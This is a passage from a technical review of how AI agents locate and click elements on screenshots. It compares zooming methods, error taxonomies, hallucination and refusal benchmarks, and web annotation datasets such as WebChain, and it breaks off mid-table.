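This rule applies to long, thin text links as well as tiny icons. It raised the model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 61.6% to 70.6%. On ScreenSpot-v2, whose screenshots are mostly much smaller, zooming on every item lowered the score from 94.3% to 91.6%, a loss of about 34 items, while zooming only on small targets gave 94.5%. Enlarging a low-resolution screenshot adds no detail, and cropping it removes context. ScreenSpot-v2 includes web pages, so the loss from zooming on every item is the closest these studies come to a result for zooming on the web.

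Pei and colleagues also had a much larger model rewrite each instruction as a description of one element. For example, it could turn "launch a new file explorer" into a request to click the "New Window" option. Rewriting alone raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score by 8.1 points, zooming alone by 9.0, and both together by 15.2. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods mostly fixed different misses. Many of the clicking model's errors on crowded screens therefore came from failing to identify which element the instruction meant, which zooming could not fix.

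### Two biases

*BAMI* sorts 50 of TianXi-Action-7B's errors on ScreenSpot-Pro by cause. The researchers covered random parts of each screenshot 300 times and mapped where the model's answers fell. They attributed 27 errors to similar regions or misleading meanings that distracted the model, which they call ambiguity bias. In 10, the model found the target but clicked to one side of it (precision bias). In 7 it did not recognise the target, and the other 6 fitted none of these descriptions.

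The BAMI method treats the two biases separately. For the precision bias, it crops the screenshot around the model's first answer, keeping 50% to 70% of the image, and runs the model again. For the ambiguity bias, it hides the area the model just chose and asks for another answer, repeating this until it has two or three candidates. Another model, such as GPT-5, then picks one using written rules, including a preference for interactive elements over plain text. Cropping alone raised the score from 51.9% to 55.2%, choosing among candidates alone raised it to 54.3%, and using both raised it to 57.8%.

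If the 50 errors are typical, ambiguity accounts for about 26 of the model's 48 points of misses and imprecise aim for about 10. Cropping recovered the equivalent of a third of the precision errors, but choosing among candidates recovered only about a tenth of the ambiguity errors. Confusion between similar elements therefore looks both more common than imprecise aim and harder to fix, though 50 errors from one model are a small sample and the categories depend on how people read the maps.

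The researchers attribute ambiguity bias to training that scores coordinates digit by digit instead of by distance from the target. That could explain a click that lands far off, but a wrong first digit would send the click to an arbitrary spot, which would rarely contain a lookalike of the target.

The table compares the methods on ScreenSpot-Pro's desktop screenshots.

| Method | Model | Without | With | Extra work for each click |
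|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomClick | UI-Venus-72B | 61.4% | 73.1% | Four quarters, then one look per zoom |
| MVP | GTA1-7B | 49.8% | 61.7% | Four more views, about twice the time |
| AdaZoom-GUI | Its own model, 4 billion parameters | 61.6% | 70.6% | A second look at small targets |
| BAMI | TianXi-Action-7B | 51.9% | 57.8% | Two or three looks in each of two rounds, and another model's choice |

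### Attention spread over the background

*V2P* attributes distraction to how GUI-Actor learns to select patches. According to the paper, training rewards weight on the target without penalising weight elsewhere, so the background takes some of the total weight and weakens or moves the peak.

Suppose the shopping page has 1,500 patches, the target's patch scores 7.3 and every other patch scores 0. The target then gets about half of the total weight. With 6,000 patches and the same scores, it gets about a fifth. The click still lands on the target because its patch has the highest weight. The click moves only if another patch scores higher, which a lookalike is far more likely to do than a patch of blank background.

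V2P adds a penalty for weight on patches outside the target's box. With a_k for the target's weight, a_i for another patch's weight and G for the set of patches outside the box, the penalty is

L = Σ_{i∈G} w_i a_i, where w_i = a_k a_i.

The penalty therefore grows with the square of a_i, so a patch with 10% of the weight is penalized a hundred times as much as one with 1%. The largest penalties fall on strong rivals such as the other "Add" buttons. GUI-Actor's training already lowers the background's share indirectly, because the weights must sum to 1, so V2P mainly changes how heavily different background patches are penalized.

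V2P also gives the most credit to patches at the centre of the target element, with credit falling off in a bell-shaped curve, whereas GUI-Actor credits every patch on the element equally. The 7-billion-parameter version of V2P scored 52.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 44.6% for GUI-Actor with the same training data. Removing the centre peak lowered the score by 5.0 points, and removing the background penalty as well lowered it by another 3.2. More of the gain came from better aim than from less distraction, although neither experiment varied how crowded the screens were.

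### Disagreement as a warning

In a two-step zoom, the model guesses where to click, then guesses again on a crop centered on the first guess. The distance between the two guesses helps indicate whether the click is right. If the first guess was correct, the target is in the middle of the crop, and the second guess should land there too. A second guess far from the middle means the model has picked a different location.

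Kim and Chelikavada (2026), in *Zoom Consistency*, define this distance, c, on a scale where the crop is 1000 units wide and high. If the crop keeps a fraction r of the screenshot's width and height, the first guess is off by ε, and the zoomed guess is exactly right, then

c = |ε| / r.

For example, a first guess 96 pixels to the right of the "Add" button's centre is off by 50 units on a page 1920 pixels wide. With r = 0.5, the zoomed guess lies 100 units from the middle of the crop.

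They tested the idea with KV-Ground-8B, a specialized grounding model that scored 80.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. It was right 87.1% of the time when c was below 30 and 75.6% when c was 250 or more. In a randomly chosen pair of one hit and one miss, c was lower for the hit about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That is a weak warning. An agent that asked the user to confirm every click with c of 250 or more would stop on 737 of the 1,581 items and catch about 57% of the misses, but three quarters of the interruptions would be unnecessary. An agent that already zooms gets the signal without extra work, so the signal may still be worth using before an action that is hard to undo, such as placing an order.

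Disagreement between the full-page and cropped predictions can reveal unstable clicks, but not mistakes the model repeats in both. If the model mistakes the neighbouring product for the second-cheapest kettle on the full page and again in the crop, c is close to zero and the click looks safe. The ambiguity errors in *BAMI* suggest that such mistakes are common.

Other methods use disagreement among a model's guesses to decide when to zoom. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) draws eight guesses from the model and zooms only if they are scattered or the model gives them low probability. It uses a larger crop when the guesses are more scattered. It reports gains of up to 13.4 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, 10.3 on UI-Vision and 4.2 on ScreenSpot-v2. Du, Yan and colleagues found in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* that regions where repeated guesses agree are more often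 right.

### The price of a second look

Each extra view takes time. GTA1-7B took 1.12 seconds per ScreenSpot-Pro item with no extra views, 1.85 seconds with two and 2.26 seconds with four. The first two extra views raised its accuracy by 11.2 points, and the next two added only 0.7. InnerZoom, which avoids a second view, took 28.3% less time on average than a two-step zoom.

A wrong first crop is a more serious problem, because later steps use only what the crop contains. If the crop is half as wide and high as the page, it contains the target only when the first guess misses by no more than a quarter of the page's width and a quarter of its height. On the shopping page, that means 480 pixels horizontally and 270 vertically. The crop still contains the correct "Add" button if the first guess is one row too low, but not if it is two rows too low.

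MVP lowers this risk by keeping the full screenshot among its views. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it corrected 209 misses on ScreenSpot-Pro but turned 46 hits into misses. In 16 of those 46, no crop contained the target, often because the instruction was vague, such as "forward". In 23, the answers were too scattered to form a group, and in 7, most views led to the same wrong element.

Zooming can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one even when the crop contains the target. Jiang and colleagues sorted ScreenSpot-Pro's items by how UI-Venus-72B did over four rounds of zooming. Their percentages imply that the model found the target and then lost it on about 80 items, or 5% of the test. In some of these, similar elements stood out more once the rest of the screen was cropped out.

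*Generalist Scanner Meets Specialist Locator* (Li, Song et al., 2025) addresses this fragility by checking each proposed click. A general-purpose model chooses regions of the screen, a specialized grounding model proposes a point, and the general-purpose model then accepts or rejects that point based on a 125-pixel square around it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OS-Atlas-4B scored 2.0% and 3.7% on their own and 35.7% together. Some of that gain may come from having Gemini name grid cells instead of writing pixel coordinates.

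A check this narrow works for an icon that looks different from its neighbours. But the square around an "Add" button on the shopping page would show little besides the word "Add". It would look the same for all forty products, so the checking model could not tell whether the button belonged to the second-cheapest kettle.

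## Why do models click the wrong element, or one that does not exist?

Zooming in does little to help a model that has picked the wrong element or given a location for something that isn't on the page. Researchers have classified these mistakes in several ways, each based on different evidence, and the evidence affects which cause they identify.

### Sorting bad clicks

Tao and colleagues sort clicks by where they land. They knew the box of every icon they had placed on their wallpapers, so they could measure the distance d from a click at (x, y) to any box [x1, y1, x2, y2]:

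d = √(dx² + dy²), where dx = max(x1 − x, 0, x − x2) and dy = max(y1 − y, 0, y − y2)

A click is correct if it lands inside the target's box. A miss is a "biased hallucination" if it lands within a set distance of the target, a "misleading hallucination" if it lands within that distance of another icon, and a "confusion hallucination" if it lands near no icon. Biased hallucinations made up much of the error in the two small models studied, and confusion hallucinations made up very little.

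The software first checks how far the click is from the target, which matters when controls are close together. Suppose the target is the "Add" button for the second-cheapest kettle, and the model clicks the middle of the heart icon beside it, 24 pixels from the button. With a threshold of 30 pixels, the software labels the click as biased, meaning a small slip, even though the kettle goes on the wish list instead of into the basket.

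Zhang and colleagues, who built the GUI-HalluBench test, sort errors by what the instruction asked for. They use "confusion hallucination" for choosing a lookalike and "fabricated hallucination" for giving coordinates for an element that doesn't exist.

*GUI-Perturbed* uses what the model wrote before it clicked to sort failures into eight kinds, in four groups (spatial, semantic, visual and reasoning). In one spatial failure, a model correctly described "Notifications" as lying between two other menu entries, then gave coordinates somewhere else. In a semantic failure, a model told to click the button above a date interpreted this as a request to save an activity to the user's favourites. In the reasoning failure, a model wrote that a "Verizon" image was at the bottom of a section, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen.

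The table applies the three schemes to the shopping page.

| What the model does | Tao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *GUI-Perturbed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks five pixels below the right "Add" button | Biased | Not a hallucination | Click region error |
| Clicks the next product's "Add" button | Misleading | Confusion | Depends on the written reasoning |
| Clicks the blank header instead of the "Add" button | Confusion | No category | Location hallucination, if the reasoning named the right button |
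| Clicks the blank header when asked for a "Sort by price" menu that isn't there | No category | Fabricated | No category |

"Confusion" means a click on nothing in one scheme and a click on a lookalike in another, so nobody should compare the two figures.

A model's written reasoning comes closest to showing why it misclicked, but it is unreliable. Asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", one model correctly named "Interactions" and then clicked a link on the right. *GUI-Perturbed* classifies this as a spatial reasoning error, although the reasoning was correct and only the coordinates were wrong, which fits the paper's own description of a location hallucination. The paper also calls spatial failures the most common group but gives no counts.

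Other papers classify these errors differently. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) limits "grounding error" to cases where the model intends to click the correct, visible target but misses it. Clicking the button for the wrong kettle after misreading a price would therefore not count as a grounding error. Jin and colleagues list eight subtypes of hallucination, including invented elements and misjudged relations between elements, and note that several often occur together.

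### How confident is a wrong click?

Tao and colleagues tested the common view that hallucinations are confident mistakes. Their measure, the peak sharpness score, uses the values v_0 to v_9 that a model gives the ten digits when it writes the leading digit of a coordinate. A model that favours 6 should also give 5 and 7 fairly high values, because those digits stand for nearby places on the screen. To calculate the score, they take the average slope on each side of the highest value m, weight each slope by the number of digits on its side, and multiply the result by m and a constant.

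The intermediate digits cancel out of those averages. For a highest digit between 1 and 8, the formula reduces to

score = m(2m − v_0 − v_9) / 2

The score therefore mostly reflects how strongly the model favours its top digit, which is still useful to know. It does not show whether 5 and 7 have higher values than 2.

On ScreenSpot, ShowUI-2B's confidence averaged 0.59 on hits, 0.54 on near misses and 0.40 on all other errors. UGround-V1-2B's averaged 0.52, 0.43 and 0.25. Confidence was almost as high on near misses as on hits, as one would expect if the model had found the right element and aimed badly, but it was lower on clicks far from the target. The scores overlap heavily, with standard deviations of about 0.3, so an agent could not use them to decide whether to trust a particular click. For Qwen2-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, the three averages were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32.

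### GUI-HalluBench

To build a test, Zhang and colleagues collected about 5,000 English and Chinese screens from phones, websites and desktop software. Three language models proposed instructions likely to mislead a model, an annotator chose and edited the best proposal, and three more annotators checked it. The test has 2,000 items, half in each language, and about a third of its screens are web pages. In about 40% of the items, the target exists but has a lookalike, such as a "Tennis" icon near "Table Tennis". In the other 60%, the target does not exist, as with a request for a PowerPoint icon on a screen without one.

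For items with a lookalike, the score is localization accuracy, the share of instructions for which the model finds the right element. For absent targets, it is the rejection rate, the share of requests that the model declines. Zhang and colleagues also tested parsing, in which a model lists every element on the screen with its position. The table covers the eleven models with all three scores and gives the average parsing score and the other two scores averaged over both languages.

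| Model | Type | Parsing | Localization accuracy | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 20.2% | 46.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Computer Use | General-purpose | 37.7% | 46.8% | 66.3% |
| Gemini-2.0 | General-purpose | 41.6% | 50.1% | 70.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | General-purpose | 55.7% | 61.2% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General-purpose | 58.1% | 63.3% | 68.7% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Specialist | 16.1% | 46.1% | 36.1% |
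| UI-TARS-7B | Specialist | 26.7% | 50.6% | 39.6% |
| JEDI-7B | Specialist | 35.1% | 62.3% | 41.3% |
| CogAgent-9B | Specialist | 38.4% | 45.7% | 35.0% |
| GUI-Actor-7B | Specialist | 51.8% | 63.5% | 59.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Specialist | 55.4% | 66.7% | 63.1% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models now. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor parsing leads to both kinds of hallucination, and models that parse well do tend to hallucinate less. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between the parsing score and the average of all the hallucination scores is 0.80.

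The evidence that poor parsing causes these errors is much weaker. Parsing and localization scores both depend on accurate boxes, so a model that writes poor coordinates will do badly on both, even if it recognises every element. Declining a request needs no coordinates, so the rejection rate is a fairer test. Among the five general-purpose models, parsing accuracy ranges from 20% to 58%, but the rejection rate stays between 65% and 71%. GPT-4o, one of the worst at parsing, declined about as often as Qwen3-VL-8B, the best.

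Specialist models that are better at parsing screens also tend to be better at rejecting requests for missing elements. One explanation is that some kinds of specialist training make a model worse at everything except giving a location. Such a model would fail both to list a screen's contents and to report that an element is missing, but the first failure would not cause the second.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies, the simpler of which is a prompt that tells the model to list all the elements before locating the target. It raised four models' average hallucination scores, where higher is better, by 1.5 to 2.6 points. GPT-4o gained 1.5 points even though only about 4% of the boxes in its lists were correct, so accurate lists can hardly explain the gain.

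The other remedy is further training on 20,000 parsed screens and 10,000 screens with hallucination labels. InternVL3.5-8B gained 5.9 points and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 7.0. Their parsing scores also rose, by 16 and 14 points, which fits the causal claim. But the training mix also contained about 1.2 million ordinary examples, mostly grounding tasks, which could have produced the gains.

### Declining a request for something absent

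GUI-HalluBench prompts models for a box and specifies that the output "must be only" four coordinates. A model that follows this format exactly can never reject a request, so the rejection rate partly measures how readily a model breaks a formatting rule.

In VenusBench-GD, the test by Zhou and colleagues, the prompt instructs the model to answer [-1, -1] if the task is infeasible. The 900 refusal items are valid instructions altered by changing a name, position or colour. Most models specialised for interfaces never gave that answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 18.1% of the time, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, which other developers made by training it further on interfaces, declined 0.2% and 0% of the time. The exception among the largest specialised models was UI-Venus-Ground-72B, which declined 51.3% of the time. If every training example has a target, training does not teach a model to report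 that one is missing.

The two tests give different results for some models. UI-TARS-7B declined about 40% of the impossible requests in GUI-HalluBench and none in VenusBench-GD. Zhou and colleagues accepted a refusal only in the prescribed form, whereas Zhang and colleagues also accepted free wording such as "not found". A model's rejection rate therefore depends a good deal on which refusals a test accepts. The tests also use different kinds of missing element.

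*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to notice a problem from its tendency to act anyway. In its test of Android screenshots, ConflictGUI, some instructions contradict themselves, such as a request to click the delete button in order to save a file. Others contradict the screen, such as a request for the red button when every button is blue. In both cases, the model should stop. On average, ten models succeeded on more than 70% of the feasible instructions but fewer than 10% of the contradictory ones. Some agents described the conflict in their reasoning and still clicked.

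Adding a short prompt to check first that the instruction made sense and matched the screen raised GPT-5's success on instructions that contradicted the screen from 1.1% to 48.4%, while its success on feasible ones stayed at 76.2%. Much of its earlier failure therefore came from not checking. The same prompt hardly helped some specialist models, such as UI-Venus-1.5-8B, which went from 2.0% to 4.0%.

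Huang and colleagues then changed the models' internal vectors. They computed one direction that separates feasible from conflicting instructions, and another that separates stopping from clicking. When a new instruction resembled the conflicting ones, the software pushed the model towards stopping. With this change, UI-Venus-1.5-8B stopped on 66.6% of the instructions that contradicted the screen, while its success on feasible ones fell from 74.6% to 71.4%. This suggests that the model's vectors contained information about the conflict that its answers did not reflect. But language models had written all the conflicting instructions, and the directions came from 600 pairs in the same dataset, so the software may also have learned to recognise the style of those instructions.

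An agent can also decline too often. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) measures both wrong refusals and missed ones on OSWorld-G, which has feasible and infeasible instructions. Most real requests are feasible, so even a low rate of false refusal can produce more wrong refusals than correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 requests ask for something absent, an agent that catches 70% of these but wrongly declines 3% of the rest will refuse 14 requests correctly and about 29 by mistake.

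### When the instruction gives only a position

Most clicks on the wrong element happen when the right one is on the page. *GUI-Perturbed* tests what happens when an instruction no longer names the target. It uses 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people recorded on real websites. Software opened saved copies of the pages in a browser and produced four versions of each: the original, one with a new visual style and shuffled buttons, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text. Each version came with two instructions, for a total of eight conditions and 3,120 items.

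The direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". For the relational instruction, the software found the nearest interactive element and described where the target was relative to it, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". Reviewers rejected steps with a wrong box or an ambiguous instruction. The test covered three models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models derived from it. The hit rates in the table are averages over runs with and without step-by-step reasoning.

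| Model | Direct | Relational | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |

Models score between 27 and 56 points lower on relational instructions. The pages and the boxes are the same in both conditions, so the models could evidently detect these targets and output their coordinates. This is some of the best evidence from web pages that an error can arise before the model works out any coordinates. Further training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages did not close the gap.

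*GUI-Perturbed* attributes the loss to weak spatial reasoning, but the relational instruction also removes the target's own text. A model can match "Submit" to a word on the screen, while "the button above 'Email'" gives it only a different element's text. Results from VenusBench-GD suggest that the missing text matters a great deal. The same three models scored only 3 to 7 points lower on its spatial items than on its plain element items, and those spatial instructions often still describe the target, as in "Find the user settings icon in the lower-left corner".

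Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap for UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 63.3 to 48.7 points. The same reasoning made GTA1-7B worse in every condition, perhaps because its developers had trained it to output only a coordinate.

Zooming the page out to 70% lowered the models' scores by 3 to 8 points. *GUI-Perturbed* concludes that the models had memorised positions at one scale, and it describes them clicking on whatever now stood where the target used to be. But the smaller targets alone could explain much of the drop, since at 70% zoom the "Add" button shrinks to about 62 by 22 pixels, half its former area.

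The new visual style had little effect on the average hit rate but changed many individual results. Across all models and settings, it turned 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits, out of 4,680 results. The zoom changed about as many results, but it turned 485 hits into misses and only 241 misses into hits. A website redesign could therefore break particular clicks without lowering a model's overall hit rate.

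### Pairs that differ in one relation

GUI-Primitives, the test by Jahin and Parvez, isolates the relation more strictly. Its 994 items form 497 pairs. The two items in a pair share a screenshot and a reference element but differ in the relation, for example "left of" and "right of", so the correct target is a different element. In about half the pairs, other words change too. A model that always clicks the most prominent element gets at most one item in each pair right.

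The test has 142 items for each of seven relations. Software generated the screens for 704 items, and the other 290 use real screenshots, some of web pages. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 19 models, hit 31% of the targets, or 32% with badly worded items removed. People chose the right element 96.9% of the time, but they only had to pick between the two candidates, while the models could click anywhere on the screen.

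Jahin and Parvez then checked where all 18,886 answers landed. The last column gives the share of correct choices among the clicks that landed on one of the two candidates.

| Relation | On the target | On the other candidate | On neither | Right choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right of | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90% |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89% |
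| First or second in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82% |
| Same row or column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 73% |
| Visible or hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55% |
| Inside or outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 55% |

They conclude that the models mostly fail to locate the candidates. If models misread "left" as "right", many clicks would land on the other candidate, but for most relations very few did. Claude Opus 4.7 clicked on a candidate in 62 of the 185 well-worded items that people had checked, and chose the correct one in 60 of those 62. The models showed no sign of using the relation only for "inside or outside" and "visible or hidden", and all the items for those two come from artificial screens.

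The last column, however, describes a favourable selection of clicks, because it leaves out those that landed on neither candidate. These include clicks on the reference element itself, which a model makes when it ignores the relation. Jahin and Parvez found that 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's lay close to the reference element. Each model also gave nearly the same point for both instructions in about a quarter of the pairs it failed. Jahin and Parvez attribute these errors to the models detecting the elements but not combining them with the relation, which fits poorly with the conclusion that the models could not locate the elements.

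Other results cast doubt on how much the test measures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.0% with the correct screenshot and 14.8% with one from a different item about the same relation. The artificial screens share a fixed layout, so a model can hit some targets without reading the screen. On the real screenshots, 96% of all clicks landed on neither candidate. The median target there covers 0.05% of the screen, a little over a third of the "Add" button's share, but small size alone is unlikely to explain so many misses.

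Results also differ on direction. In GUI-Primitives, 15 of the 19 models did better with "left of" than with "right of", and the average gap across all 19 was about 17 points. The three models in *GUI-Perturbed* did best with "right". Jahin and Parvez suggest that models favour the left because interfaces put important controls there. The opposite result on the saved web pages in *GUI-Perturbed* makes it more likely that each result reflects the layouts in its own test.

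### Two marks on the screenshot

Jahin and Parvez also tried Set-of-Mark, with marks on the two candidates only.

| Model | Without marks | With two marks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% | 57 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10% | 52% | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% | 9 |

The gains are weaker evidence than they seem that finding the candidates is the hard part. A model that picks one of two marks at random gets 50%, and OS-Atlas-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B ended up only slightly above that. On list positions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 81% to about 49% when the marks appeared. Either these two models cannot apply the relations even when shown the candidates, or they read marks poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 50%, probably because many of its replies named neither mark. Only GPT-5's result clearly fits Jahin and Parvez's explanation.

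An agent could not use this method, because whoever draws the marks must already know the correct element. The method also narrows the model's choice to two elements, one of them correct, on a shopping page that has about two hundred. Jahin and Parvez present it as a diagnostic and warn that the gains may not carry over to screens with many marks. Ordinary Set-of-Mark numbers every element, so the model has to search them all. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* recommends that the software check each target against the live screen before acting, to catch replies that name a nonexistent number.

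### Poor location or poor spatial reasoning?

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The instruction "the button to the right of Save" names only "Save", so a model has to find "Save", look at what surrounds it and choose the element on the right. If it goes wrong while moving from "Save" to its neighbours, it clicks neither candidate. Jahin and Parvez count that as a failure to locate the candidates, while *GUI-Perturbed* would count it as a failure of spatial reasoning.

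On the web pages of *GUI-Perturbed*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 87% of the targets when the instructions named them and 45% of the same targets when the instructions gave only a relation. It hit 3% on the real screenshots of GUI-Primitives, but Jahin and Parvez report no run in which the instructions named those targets. If the model had also scored 3% with named targets, the problem would lie in the tiny targets or the handling of coordinates rather than the relations. If it had scored 60%, their results would support the finding in *GUI-Perturbed* that the model does worse when given only a relation.

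For web pages, the comparison in *GUI-Perturbed* is the better evidence, since only the instruction changed. On the paired items, the strongest models rarely confused left with right once they reached a candidate. Together, these results suggest that models can find a named element and understand the relation, but often fail to get from that element to an unnamed neighbour. Neither study tested a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, which may do this much better.

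The "Add" button for the second-cheapest kettle poses the same problem, but neither test directly covers such a page. Reviewers for *GUI-Perturbed* rejected any step whose direct instruction matched more than one element, which would have ruled out all forty "Add" buttons.

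## Why is data linking intent, bounding box and DOM element scarce?

A model could learn to choose among forty identical "Add" buttons from aligned annotations that record people making that choice. Researchers have published a few hundred thousand aligned annotations for web pages, compared with well over a hundred million simpler records.

### One complete record

The table shows an aligned annotation for the shopping page. For each part, it also lists an easily collected source and what that source leaves out.

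| Part | Value for the second-cheapest kettle | Cheap source | What the source lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | "Add the second-cheapest kettle to the basket" | A language model that writes tasks | Where to click |
| Screenshot | The 1920 by 1080 page before the click | Software that opens public web addresses | An intent and any labels |
| Bounding box | [796, 464, 884, 496] | The browser, which computes every element's box | Which box suits which intent |
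| DOM element | `#products li:nth-child(12) button`, with the role "button" and the name "Add" | The page's code | Which element suits which intent |
| Action | A click at (840, 480) | Recordings of people browsing | Why the person clicked, and labels for everything else |

The selector in the fourth row picks the button inside the twelfth product on the list. The accessibility node could not do this because it is identical for all forty buttons.

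Each part can also be used to check the others. The DOM element's bounding box should contain the click, and the screenshot should show an "Add" button there. If the screenshot shows a loading page instead, the software captured it at the wrong moment.

One click can match several DOM elements. A button may contain a separate element for its text, and clicking either has the same effect. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) therefore accepts the nearest clickable element containing the labelled one, and every visible element inside that clickable element. *WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024), in which one person directs another's browsing by chat, converts a model's coordinates to the smallest element at that point.

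A model that works only from screenshots never sees the DOM, so it could learn from records that contain just an intent, a screenshot and a box. When Fan and colleagues train models on WebChain, they reward a click if it lands inside the box, and they don't use the selector to score it. The DOM is still useful for computing boxes and checking records, but the shortage that could affect a screenshot-only model's clicks is in intents tied to boxes.

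### Cheap parts, rare combination

Descriptions of elements with their boxes are no longer scarce. *CogAgent* (Hong, Wang et al., 2023) used addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to capture 400,000 screenshots, and recorded every visible DOM element and its box. This gave 140 million question-and-answer pairs linking an element's code to its position. *GUICourse* (Chen, Cui et al., 2024) produced 10 million annotated screenshots in a similar way.

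Web pages are easier to label in this way than Windows programs, which have no standard equivalent of the DOM. In *WinSpot*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2025) used one model to find the icons in Windows screenshots and another to describe them, then checked and corrected about 5,000 results by hand.

None of this extraction produces intents, so a person or a model still has to decide that a user who wants the second-cheapest kettle needs the twelfth "Add" button.

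Recordings of people using websites have the opposite gap, because they label very little of each page. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports that Mind2Web pages have 2,473 DOM nodes on average, while a person doing a task acts on a page a median of six times, on one element each time. On the shopping page, the click on the correct "Add" button labels one of about two hundred things.

A recorded click also has no stated intent unless someone wrote down the goal first, and even then the goal usually covers a whole session. To buy a kettle, for example, a person might open the "Kitchen" menu, choose "Kettles", scroll and then click "Add". The recording links all four actions to the same goal, but it doesn't show that the first click was meant to open a product category.

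### How Fan and colleagues collected WebChain

To build WebChain, published in March 2026, Fan and colleagues first listed what each website offers, how users can sort and filter, and which controls depend on others, such as a "Model" menu that stays empty until the user picks a brand. A language model then wrote tasks within those limits, to avoid requests such as sorting by user reviews on a site without that option. The tasks range from looking up a phone number to combining several filters or booking a flight and adding priority boarding to its first leg.

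The tasks should therefore all be possible. The shopping page has no "Sort by price" menu, so no task would involve using one. A model trained on such tasks gets no practice in reporting that an element is missing.

Human annotators then carried out the tasks on the live websites. A recording tool ran in the background and saved the following for each step:

- the DOM before and after the action
- the action, its coordinates and the target's bounding box
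- the target's CSS selectors, its XPath (another way to write an element's place in the DOM) and its text

The released records also include screenshots of the visible part of the page and of its full length, along with the accessibility tree.

Software then added the box, type and text of every other interactive element on the screen. In the kettle example, this would produce one click with a known purpose and many labels with no known purpose. Those labels are the same kind of data that Hong and colleagues extracted by the million. A vision-language model also wrote a reason for each action. Its input included what the person had clicked, so it could produce a plausible reason that was not the person's own.

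"Human-annotated" describes only the clicks, because models wrote the tasks and the step-by-step reasons. The clicks are still valuable because a person who completes a task shows that it can be done and which elements it involves. However, the intents may be worded more uniformly than those real users would type.

WebChain has 31,725 sessions and 317,993 steps from 428 web domains. A session averages about ten steps and 1.07 minutes. The steps include scrolling, which has no target element, so somewhat fewer steps have complete aligned annotations.

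### WebChain and its predecessors

Fan and colleagues compare their dataset with three earlier collections of human sessions. The table sets their step counts beside those in the original papers.

| Dataset | Sessions | Websites | Steps, according to Fan and colleagues | Steps in the original paper | Who wrote the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (2023) | 2,350 | 137 | 17,155 | 7.3 actions per task on average | Crowd workers, who saw sample tasks from ChatGPT |
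| WebLINX (2024) | 2,337 | 155 | More than 100,000 | 100,514, including 39,305 chat messages | One annotator, by chat, during the session |
| GUIAct, multi-step part (2024) | 5,696 | 121 | 44,000 | 44,000 | Language models, with corrections by annotators |
| WebChain (2026) | 31,725 | 428 | 318,000 | 317,993 | A language model limited to each site's functions |

The figure for Mind2Web is exactly 2,350 times 7.3, so Fan and colleagues probably calculated it from the rounded average. Much less of that dataset is available for training on screenshots. *ShowUI* (2024) reports 7,775 training actions for the version that pairs each page's code with its screenshot, because Deng and colleagues set aside more than half of the tasks for testing.

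The WebLINX figure is more misleading, because only 33,865 of the dataset's steps are clicks. Counting text entry, form submissions and menu choices as well, about 40,000 actions have a target element. By that count, WebChain is up to eight times as large as WebLINX, compared with about three times in Fan and colleagues' table.

Fan and colleagues list only the multi-step sessions from GUIAct, which is part of the GUICourse data. They leave out its 67,000 single instructions, each tied to an element on a screenshot. GPT-4V wrote these instructions and people checked them. The instructions come from about 13,000 websites, roughly thirty times as many as WebChain covers.

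Fan and colleagues' table also shows that all three earlier datasets already had screenshots, coordinates and bounding boxes. The accessibility tree is the only listed feature that WebChain has and all three lack. Mind2Web and WebLINX also include the DOM, so they already linked a person's goal to a box and a DOM element. WebChain's main contribution is its size. It has more than five times as many sessions as the multi-step part of GUIAct.

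### Annotators' time and pay

Hong and colleagues offer an early example of how slow manual labelling can be. More than ten annotators collected over 2,000 screenshots from phones and computers, at least 20 for each app or website. For each screenshot, they named five buttons and three other clickable areas, wrote two questions about the content, and described one operation a user might want to perform. They then answered the questions and wrote the steps for the operation, with the positions of the elements involved. This work produced one intended operation per screenshot, while the automatic method produced about 350 pairs.

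Several teams have published what they paid. The last column is the pay divided by the average number of actions (clicks for WebLINX), with renminbi converted at about seven to the dollar.

| Work | Pay per item | Time per item | Pay per action |
|---|---|---|---|
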